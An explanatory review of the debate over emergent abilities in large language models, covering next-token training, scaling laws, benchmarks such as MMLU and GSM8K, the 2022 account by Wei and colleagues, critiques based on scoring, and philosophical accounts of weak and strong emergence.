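# Emergent abilities and world models in large language models

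## How language models are trained, scaled and tested

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and by adding one likely piece after another it can write a reply, a translation or a program. The main phase of training teaches a model only to predict text, yet finished models can do tasks that nobody trained them for. Some of these abilities seemed to appear abruptly as developers built larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Researchers have argued ever since about whether the jumps are real or result from how tests are scored. A related dispute is whether a system that learns only to predict sequences develops a world model, an internal representation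 of whatever the sequences describe. Both disputes involve a few basic ideas about training, scale and testing.

### Predicting the next token

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, all from a fixed list. The list used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had 50,257 tokens. For GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, the average token was about 0.7 of a word, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

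A language model is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The model takes in tokens and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The parameters start out random, so the probabilities are useless at first. The training program takes a stretch of real text, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens.

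Training nudges the model's parameters to reduce a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and the logarithm is natural. Suppose the model has read "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. At 0.1 the penalty is 2.30, at 0.01 it is 4.61, and at 1 it is 0. The loss is the average of these penalties over a large body of text, so lower is better. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8.

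Halving $p$ always adds 0.69 to the loss, whether $p$ drops from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.002 to 0.001. The loss therefore reflects improvements far too small to change an exam score, and much of the later argument depends on this.

No model can bring the loss down to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Hundreds of words could follow "She ordered a", for example. According to *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), the loss of an improving model converges to the entropy rate of the text, which is the average unpredictability per token that would remain even for an ideal predictor.

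### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues measured how loss changes with scale by training models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell smoothly with the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation, as long as neither of the other two was limiting it. Each trend was close to a power law, meaning that multiplying the quantity by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters, for example, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide hardly affected the loss.

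A pure power law would eventually reach zero, which real text rules out. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, used a form with a floor:

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{a}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $L_\infty$ is the floor, and $N_0$ and $a$ are constants that researchers fit to measured losses. The same form works with data or computation in place of $N$.

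For a worked example, the most useful measurements come from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of those results from the colours of the dots in a published figure and fitted the curve again. With unlimited data, their fit comes to

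$$L(N) \approx 1.817 + \left(\frac{52\ \text{million}}{N}\right)^{0.348}$$

which gives a loss of 2.17 at one billion parameters, 1.98 at ten billion and 1.89 at a hundred billion. Each tenfold increase removes a little over half of what remains above the floor. In terms of probability, the typical (geometric mean) chance that the model gives to the right token goes from 11% to 14% to 15%. These are small gains for a hundredfold increase in size, and nobody looking at them alone would expect a model to start passing exams.

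The cost of training follows from a simple count. In reading one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to nudge the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens the training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and $6 \times 174.6\ \text{billion} \times 300\ \text{billion}$ is about $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need ten years.

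The formula also shows that a developer can use the same amount of compute to train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor measure of scale. This is one reason why scaling curves, which plot performance against scale, often have training compute on the horizontal axis.

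Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because a smaller model costs less to run.

The constants in these laws are less reliable than their shape. Besiroglu and colleagues found that one of the three fits by Hoffmann and colleagues did not match the underlying data, because the fitting program had stopped too early. The fit's error bars were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Correcting the fit changed the constants, but the loss still fell smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since different experimental conditions can give different slopes. Within the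 measured range, though, the loss is among the most predictable quantities in the field.

### Prompting and further training

After this training, a model can only continue a text. Users usually get it to perform a task by prompting, which means writing a text whose natural continuation is the answer. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt also contains a few worked examples. Neither changes the model's parameters. Any learning from the examples happens while the model processes the prompt, which is why it is called in-context learning.

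Chain-of-thought prompting leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) gives multi-step word problems as the typical use. The model predicts each step from the text before it, including the steps it has already written, so a long calculation becomes a series of short ones.

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters through further training on a narrower set of data, often thousands of examples of a single task. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe today's reasoning models as language models that go through reinforcement learning after their original training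 and search over possible solutions while answering.

The choice of method can greatly affect a score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on school mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It solved 20.6% of new problems when it wrote out its working, and 5.2% when trained to give the answer straight away. A scaling curve that mixed the two methods would show a fourfold jump with no change in scale.

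### Benchmarks and chance level

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, plus a rule for turning a model's outputs into a score. In a multiple-choice test, the usual rule is to take the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Under exact match, the model writes its own answer and gets credit only if that answer matches the reference answer exactly.

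The chance level is the score that random guessing would get on average. A model with no ability would score about 25% on a test with four options per question, but usually close to zero under exact match, because there are far more wrong answers than right ones. Scores on short tests also vary by luck. On 100 four-option questions, random guessing will score between about 17% and 33% roughly 95% of the time.

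Both rules apply a threshold, giving full credit or none. Suppose a small model assigns the right option a probability of 0.05 and a larger model assigns it 0.30, while both assign 0.35 to one of the wrong options. Both models score zero. A still larger model that assigns 0.36 to the right option and 0.30 to that wrong one gets full marks. A continuous measure, such as the loss or the Brier score (a squared error on the probabilities), would show the improvement at each step.

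Three benchmarks come up again and again in the debate over emergence.

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a collection of 15,908 exam questions with four options each. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gathered the questions from practice exams and similar sources for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). They cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the estimate for experts is about 90%.

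GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school word problems from Cobbe and colleagues, each taking two to eight steps. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must work out how many each person gets (six). Only the final number is scored, so a model that makes a mistake at any step gets no credit for the problem. Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend in their fine-tuning results and estimated that a score of 80% would require a model with $10^{16}$ parameters, more than 50,000 times the size of GPT-3. They called the extrapolation naive, and it soon proved too pessimistic. A year later Wei and Tay reported 57% for chain-of-thought prompting with PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues put its training compute at $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, about eight times GPT-3's.

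BIG-Bench is a suite of more than 200 tasks contributed by researchers from many places. The tasks are deliberately varied and include arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and transliterating from the phonetic alphabet. Scoring rules differ between tasks, so "performance on BIG-Bench" can mean several different things.

### A smooth loss and uneven scores

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, all on 300 billion tokens, which makes it easy to compare loss with scores across the family. They found that loss followed a power law in training compute with only small deviations. The losses in the table below come from the curve that Henighan and colleagues give for these models. The curve assumes that compute is used efficiently, but the small models saw far more text than was efficient for their size, so their real losses would be somewhat higher. The addition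 scores are few-shot results from Brown and colleagues under exact match, and the MMLU scores are few-shot results from Hendrycks and colleagues, who tested four of the sizes.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss from the fitted curve | Two-digit addition | MMLU (chance: 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.45 | 2.0% | – |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.33 | 4.1% | – |
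| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2.25 | 3.5% | – |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2.19 | 4.5% | – |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 2.12 | 8.9% | 25.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.03 | 11.9% | 24.9% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.97 | 55.5% | 26.0% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.73 | 100% | 43.9% |

Between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, the loss falls by about 3%, while the addition score more than quadruples. The increase comes at a larger scale for three-digit addition, where the 13-billion-parameter model gets fewer than one in ten sums right and the largest model gets 80% right. On MMLU, three successive models score at about chance, and the fourth scores nearly 19 points above it.

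Some of this abruptness may come from uneven gaps in compute between the models. Most neighbours in the table differ two- or threefold, but the last two differ almost fourteenfold, and a model halfway between them might have had an MMLU score halfway between theirs. A wide gap does not explain the jump in two-digit addition, which falls within an ordinary doubling of size. Brown and colleagues found no such jump on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, where scores rose steadily with model size, much as the loss would suggest. On other tasks, the score stays at chance level through several increases in model size and then rises, while the loss falls at its usual pace throughout.

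## The 2022 account of emergent abilities

GPT-3's jump in arithmetic was one of the first examples of a pattern that researchers kept finding over the next two years. Wei and colleagues collected the examples, proposed a definition and asked whether even larger models would gain more abilities in the same way.

### The definition and its source

The idea comes from physics. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that scientists could reconstruct everything else from those laws. The behaviour of many particles cannot simply be extrapolated from the properties of a few. Anderson's most striking example was superconductivity, which physicists took 30 years to explain even though they knew every law they needed.

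Fifty years later, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, applied the idea to AI, defining emergence generally as a change in quantity that leads to a change in kind. For instance, a small piece of uranium does nothing special, but enough of it in one place produces a nuclear reaction. Wei and colleagues narrowed Steinhardt's definition to abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack. They argued that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models.

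On a scaling curve, such an ability should stay flat at chance level up to some critical scale, then rise well above chance. Wei and colleagues compared this to a phase transition, the physicists' term for an abrupt change such as freezing. Their one-sentence definition does not require the rise to be steep, and other researchers have used "emergent" in several different senses.

Most of their curves have training compute on the horizontal axis. Parameter counts give similar shapes, because developers had usually increased the two together.

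### The curves

The main evidence is eight scaling curves from five model families: GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM and LaMDA (a Google dialogue model). The table gives some of the thresholds that Wei and colleagues listed for few-shot tasks.

| Task | First model above chance | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
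| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of all subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

In arithmetic, the threshold marks the first visible rise in accuracy, when accuracy can still be low. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 is listed as the threshold for three-digit problems, though it got fewer than one in ten right. The largest GPT-3 is listed for four- and five-digit problems, but Brown and colleagues found that it solved only about a quarter of the four-digit ones and a tenth of the five-digit ones. Where a curve "starts to rise" is also partly a matter of judgement. Wei and Tay, summarising the same work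 for a general audience, described GPT-3's scores in multi-digit addition as flat up to 13 billion parameters.

The scores seem to reflect some kind of calculation. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions in their test and found only 17. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one.

On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing on average, while models of 70 to 280 billion parameters, trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, did far better. No family had a model in between. Gopher's two largest versions differ by a factor of 43 in training compute, and Chinchilla's by a factor of 66. These gaps are even wider than the one in GPT-3's family, so the curves cannot show whether the ability appeared suddenly.

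Word in Context was the most dramatic case. Each question gives two sentences that share a word, and the model must judge whether the word has the same meaning in both, so chance is 50%. GPT-3 scored 48.6% with one worked example in the prompt. Brown and colleagues suspected that it failed because it reads text only from left to right, and they suggested trying a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Chinchilla later failed as well. But PaLM, which also reads from left to right, scored clearly above chance at 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, so the left-to-right design did not prevent a model from doing the task.

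Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was almost as large as PaLM. It scored 51.3% with one worked example and 58.5% with several, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). Whether a model of that size has the ability therefore depends on the prompt. GPT-3 also reached about 55% with several examples, but Wei and colleagues noted that this result did not hold on the official test set.

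Wei and colleagues aggregated results from the two years since GPT-3's release, as Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani explained in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022). The team trained no new models, so the curves have only as many points as there were existing models in each family: 13 for LaMDA, eight for GPT-3, four each for Gopher and Chinchilla, and three for PaLM. Each larger PaLM model used eight to nine times as much compute as the one before it.

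### Techniques that help only large models

Wei and colleagues also counted a technique as emergent if it made no difference or lowered scores until the model was large enough. They compared a model's scores with and without the technique, so chance level was not the baseline.

Chain-of-thought prompting is the best-known example. Writing out its steps improved LaMDA's performance on mathematical word problems only once the model reached 68 billion parameters, or about 10²³ FLOPs. Adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" to a problem, with no worked examples, helped only the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

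Instruction tuning fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it will follow instructions for tasks it has not seen. In the experiments that Wei and colleagues cited, instruction tuning lowered scores for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised them at 68 billion.

Another technique tests how well a model can judge its own answers. The model proposes an answer, and the tester then asks whether that answer is true and records the probability the model gives to "true". The usual method instead uses the probability the model gave to its chosen option when answering. Anthropic tested both methods on four models, and asking the model about its answer worked better only for the largest, which had 52 billion parameters.

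The scratchpad technique has by far the lowest threshold. Researchers fine-tune a model to write down the intermediate results of a calculation, such as the running digits of a sum. This helped with eight-digit addition from only 40 million parameters and about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, over a thousand times less compute than chain-of-thought prompting needed, so how researchers draw out an ability can matter as much as the size of the model. Both techniques get the model to write out its working, but scratchpad training teaches the procedure for one task directly, while chain-of-thought prompting relies on what the model learned from ordinary text.

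### The list of 137 abilities

Wei argued in a blog post, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, that emergence was common. His list consists of 67 tasks from BIG-Bench, 51 subjects from MMLU, seven tasks from individual papers and 12 techniques. The total depends partly on how the benchmarks divide their questions. High-school microeconomics and high-school macroeconomics, for example, count as two abilities.

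Two of the co-authors produced the BIG-Bench entries by classifying all 210 tasks by hand. They called a task emergent if both were confident that its scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above it. They set no numerical cutoff for "near chance" because, they argued, any cutoff would also involve a subjective choice. Their published lists contain 67 emergent tasks, 58 on which scores rose smoothly, and 45 on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these categories, often because the results were too noisy or unrelated to scale.

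Smooth improvement was nearly as common as emergence. The researchers found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Tasks involving analogies or emotional understanding were often emergent, but fewer mathematical tasks were emergent than the researchers had expected. Performance on several simple arithmetic tasks improved smoothly, but a modified version of arithmetic was emergent.

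Most of the individual cases on the list also rest on little data. Of the 118 entries from BIG-Bench and MMLU, 92 first appeared in the largest model of a family. In those cases, only the last point on the family's curve is above chance, so a sudden jump would look the same as the start of a gradual climb.

### Could the scoring explain the jumps?

Wei and colleagues themselves suggested that some of the jumps might come from how tests are scored. For instance, exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress on long sums and multi-step problems.

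To check whether the smaller models were really making no progress, they looked at the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence. Three of the tasks required written answers and three were multiple-choice. The loss improved on all six, even among models of up to 27 billion parameters whose scores were still close to chance. On the written tasks, the loss began to improve faster at about the scale where the scores rose sharply.

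On the multiple-choice tasks, however, a falling loss did not always mean that a model was getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the loss on the wrong options fell too. Wei and colleagues traced this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. Suppose a model picks one of two options at random and gives it a probability of 99%. The correct option gets 99% half the time and 1% the other half, for an average loss of 2.31. A model that always gives each option 50% has a loss of only 0.69, but it is no better at identifying the correct answer. The probabilities of right and wrong options diverged only at larger scales, and accuracy rose as they did.

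In a second check, Wei and colleagues scored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which counts the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. The jumps remained under every measure they tried.

Wei and colleagues concluded that a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jump on many classification tasks, such as Word in Context, where an answer cannot be half right. This is a good reply to the point about partial credit, but scoring could still explain some of the jumps, because multiple-choice accuracy also applies a threshold and can hide gradual gains. They also acknowledged that they could not use the falling loss to predict where a score would jump.

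### How the thresholds moved

Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. They pointed to 14 BIG-Bench tasks, including spotting anachronisms and answering questions in Persian, on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. PaLM also used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Possible reasons for its better results include more multilingual text and code in its training data and its splitting of numbers into single digits. Nobody had tested these explanations separately, because retraining such a large model for each one would have cost too much.

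The model size needed for following instructions fell within months. Another team got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models.

The model size needed to reach a given score has continued to fall. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025), the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. Training compute has fallen much less than parameter count, because developers now train small models on very large amounts of text. The table compares some small recent models with GPT-3. The recent models' scores come from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), and the test set-ups may differ somewhat.

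| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | MMLU (chance: 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 26.3% |
| Gamayun, without instruction data (2025) | 1.5 billion | 2.7 × 10²² | 29.0% |
| Gamayun, with instruction data (2025) | 1.5 billion | 2.7 × 10²² | 43.9% |
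| Qwen3 (2025) | 0.6 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 52.8% |

Qwen3's smallest version beats the largest GPT-3 with about 300 times fewer parameters but only 2.4 times less compute. It also solves 59.6% of the GSM8K word problems, slightly more than PaLM did with 900 times the parameters and about 20 times the compute. These figures slightly understate the compute behind Qwen3, because part of its training text came from other language models and the figures leave out the compute used to train and run those models.

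The two Gamayun rows are the clearest evidence that the threshold depends on the data. The models have the same size and training compute, but the developers added instructions to the training text of one of them. This raised the MMLU score from just above chance to that of the largest GPT-3, with roughly the training compute of the GPT-3 that scored at chance. Small models may have done poorly on MMLU partly because they lacked practice in answering questions of this form.

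Small models can now also do arithmetic and Word in Context. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports about 99% accuracy on three-digit addition for an 8-billion-parameter model given no worked examples. The model treats every whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it can give the answer in a single step.

Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, built a new version of Word in Context because recent models may have seen the original during training. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 59% and 70% when they answered directly, and two models with 70 billion scored about 74%. Listing the word's possible meanings in the prompt raised the average across six models from 67.7% to 71.9%. Many of the remaining errors came from models drawing finer distinctions than the human annotators did, such as between a social club and a club that acts as a governing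 body. Some of what looked like a missing ability in 2022 may have been uncertainty about what the question meant.

Some thresholds may not fall this way. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) describes a steady rise in what models can do per parameter, but Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found no such trend for obscure facts. Li asked a large set of models 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well known to very obscure. Across 100 open models with known release dates, newer ones recalled no measurably larger share of the facts than older ones of the same size. A better-trained model can learn a more efficient way to add numbers, but it cannot work out the year a minor museum opened, so it has to use parameters to store that year.

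## What "emergent" can mean

Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, found at least four uses of "emergent" in research on language models. Some researchers call an ability emergent if nobody trained the model for it. Others mean nearly the opposite, that the model learned the ability from its training data. Some use Wei and colleagues' definition, and others mean an ability that appears suddenly and unpredictably.

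Rogers (2025), in *Part 2. Facts on LLMs*, reports a survey of 220 researchers and doctoral students in language processing. Most took "emergence" to mean roughly the same as generalisation (doing well on cases unlike those in the training data), and most did not believe in emergence. It is hard to tell what they were rejecting, since few researchers would deny that language models generalise to some extent.

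### Five properties and how to test them

Rogers and Luccioni suggest that abilities learned from the training data could simply be called "learned". Leaving out that use of "emergent" and adding one from the study of complex systems gives five properties the word can describe. An ability may be absent in small models and present in large ones, appear sharply, be unpredictable, arise without the model being trained for it, or reflect a new level of organisation inside the model.

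Researchers would test whether an ability is absent in small models and present in large ones by training models of several sizes on the same data in the same way, then checking whether the small ones score at chance and the large ones clearly above it. A large model can pass this test without doing anything new. Rogers and Luccioni point out that if the training text contained material similar to the test questions, a larger model would do better just because it can store more of that material.

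Berti and colleagues discuss a measure of how sharply a score curve rises, which critics of the 2022 account have used. It divides the gap between a model family's best and worst scores by the median step from one size to the next. For example, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have steps of 5, 10 and 70 points, so the result is 85/10, or 8.5. GPT-3's two-digit addition scores give about 33. The critics counted only values above 100 as emergent, a threshold Berti and colleagues consider too strict. The measure also can never exceed 2 in a family of three models, however sudden the jump, and this flaw matters for the 2022 evidence because PaLM is such a family.

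Whether a property is unpredictable depends on who is predicting it and how. In *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) distinguishes between deducing a property from a system's parts, foreseeing it before anyone has observed it, and forecasting the path of a chaotic system. The debate about language models is mostly about the narrower question of whether scores from smaller models are enough to forecast a larger model's score. A fair test is for researchers to publish a forecast before training the larger model, stating their method and margin of error.

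Jason Wei argued in 2023 that performance on some problems can be forecast from models with a thousandth of the compute, while on others it can't be forecast even from models with half. Rogers and Luccioni reply that the thousandfold figure comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, whose developers knew the target test in advance and had worked to make scaling predictable. Nobody had done similar preparation for the BIG-Bench tasks, so some of the unpredictability may reflect that.

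"Not explicitly trained for" can mean that the training data contained nothing that could teach the ability, or only that the developers did not know it was there. Rogers and Luccioni remark that in the second, looser sense, training becomes "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". ChatGPT could produce plausible, though often illegal, chess moves, which is unsurprising because so many records of chess games are online.

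Showing that an ability is emergent in the stricter sense requires searching the training text or, better, retraining the model without the relevant material. A search for exact matches, like the one Brown and colleagues ran for GPT-3's arithmetic problems, can miss close variants. Rogers and Luccioni cite a finding that about 30% of the test questions in three popular question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the training data. They knew of no ability that anyone had shown to be emergent in the strict sense.

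It is also unclear how much researchers would have to remove from the training data. Rogers asks whether they would need to exclude translated texts, word lists, or all French for translation into French to count as emergent. No model could pass the strictest version of this test, because it could not learn French without seeing any.

To test for a new level of organisation, researchers have to look inside the model. Berti and colleagues suggest asking whether a compact mechanism tracks the ability, whether changing it changes the behaviour, and whether its state predicts the behaviour without reference to the individual weights (parameters). Researchers have begun to gather such evidence for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 on Wei's list remain untested this way.

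### How the properties come apart

GPT-3's steady gains on TriviaQA show that an ability can arise without deliberate training and without a jump. Berti and colleagues describe a comparison by Sun and Wang of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve performance curves had a sharp transition. However, pooling many model families can blur jumps that happen at a different size in each family, so this is weaker evidence against jumps than it looks.

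An ability can depend on model size even when researchers fine-tune for it directly. For example, scratchpad training for long addition did not help the smallest models.

A sharp change can also be predictable. Physicists predicted the Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that some dilute gases can form, before anyone had made one. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which language models' scores on MMLU and GSM8K began to rise once the loss fell below a certain value, whatever the model's size. Because loss is predictable, a developer who knew that value could estimate when a larger model would reach it.

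Physics also shows that abrupt change and new organisation can occur separately. Water's density changes abruptly when it boils, but McKenzie argues that a liquid and a gas do not differ in kind, because the right changes in pressure and temperature can turn one smoothly into the other. Glasses acquire new properties gradually as they cool.

### Weak and strong emergence

Anderson never suggested that large systems escape the laws governing their parts, but some earlier thinkers made stronger claims about emergence. *Emergent Properties*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the philosopher C. D. Broad, who held in 1925 that some properties of a whole "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other arrangements.

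*Varieties of Emergence*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, distinguishes strong from weak emergence. In strong emergence, truths about the whole do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. In weak emergence, they are merely unexpected given the principles at that level. The philosopher Mark Bedau defines weak emergence more exactly, as large-scale behaviour that can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. Bedau thinks the evidence currently supports only weak emergence.

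Almost nobody in this debate claims strong emergence, because a language model's output follows from its parameters and input by ordinary arithmetic. Even when software picks tokens at random, anyone who records the random numbers can reproduce the result. A person with the parameters and enough time could work out every test score by hand.

Bedau's weak emergence fits better, since training a model is often the only known way to find out what it will be able to do. But his criterion requires that no shorter derivation exists, and a failed forecast shows only that nobody has found one yet.

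### The complex-systems criticism

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that test scores alone cannot show emergence. The paper starts from the word's meaning in the study of complex systems, where a system has emergent properties when a shorter description, using a few large-scale quantities, predicts its behaviour without the underlying details. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from properties such as pressure, without knowing the position and speed of every molecule. Replacing many details with a few broader quantities is called coarse-graining, and the change that makes it possible can be gradual.

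Their next premise is that language models and water get their structure from different sources. Water molecules are alike and follow simple rules, so any large-scale pattern must come from their interactions. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. Training a language model, by contrast, adjusts each parameter individually to fit a huge body of already structured text. In these "knowledge-in" systems, training may build an ability piece by piece, with no simpler organisation behind it. Such systems can still show emergence. Birds, for example, are products of evolution, but scientists can explain how a flock avoids obstacles from a few local rules, such as keeping a distance from neighbours and flying in the same direction.

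A jump in a score does not provide such an explanation. A program may fail every test until the programmer adds the last loop and then pass them all, and Krakauer and colleagues would not call that emergence. They also question the comparison with phase transitions, because temperature is a single quantity, while the "scale" of a language model combines billions of interacting parameters with vast and varied training text.

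They conclude that anyone claiming emergence must identify coarse-grained variables inside the network that explain or predict the behaviour without reference to individual weights and activations (the numbers the network computes while processing an input). Evidence for this could include compressed representations that the model actually uses, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, or one mechanism that serves several tasks. In one study they consider promising, a sudden fall in loss coincided with the appearance of an internal representation of syntax. They regard internal world models as especially suggestive but incomplete evidence.

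The point about scores is sound, because the same curve could come from a compact new mechanism or from thousands of unrelated tricks. It is less clear whether a compact mechanism, if someone found one, would count as emergent. Krakauer and colleagues accept that all engineered systems screen off irrelevant details, but say that people rarely call them emergent because they arise by design. Developers of language models choose the training objective and the data but do not design the mechanisms that training produces. Whether such a mechanism is engineered or emergent therefore depends partly on what "trained for" means, which Rogers and Luccioni found hard to settle.

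Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A system has an emergent capability if a coarse-grained mechanism lets it do a task. Intelligence, in their sense, means using such mechanisms to solve a broad range of problems efficiently, often by applying an idea from one field in another. For instance, physicists use the inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. A pocket calculator is far better than people at arithmetic, but it cannot adapt its methods to a new kind of problem.

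In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues judged that language models had emergent capabilities at best. Higher scores alone would not change that verdict, because a system could achieve them with an ever larger collection of separate methods. They contrast this with an experiment in which monkeys and people learned associations between symbols by trial and error and developed similar patterns of brain activity. People could also form the pattern within minutes of hearing an explanation. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has shown the same in a language model. But a prompt changes a model's activations immediately, so researchers could test whether an explanation in the prompt produces a similarly compact pattern.

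### The case for calling all of it emergent

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from some of the same ideas. Each artificial neuron only adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result. The network can recognise a cat or translate a sentence, though no single neuron can. Because the neurons' responses are nonlinear, the layers cannot be reduced to one simple calculation, and small changes can have large effects. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one initial weight by about one part in ten billion affected training as much as choosing a whole new set of initial weights.

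Havlík infers that nobody can derive a network's abilities from the behaviour of its neurons and, applying Bedau's idea, suggests that an ability becomes known only when training produces it. On this view, abilities that improve smoothly are just as emergent as those that appear suddenly. Sharp onset, dependence on size and the absence of explicit training often accompany emergence but do not define it. Havlík points out that if developers had built only very large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail, but the abilities would still exist and have the same causes.

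Havlík therefore thinks that arguments about scoring, loss and prompting miss the main point. Some researchers say an ability is not truly emergent if the model needs examples in its prompt. Havlík replies that a worked example, like the question itself, is just more input to the neurons, so the resulting behaviour still belongs to the whole model.

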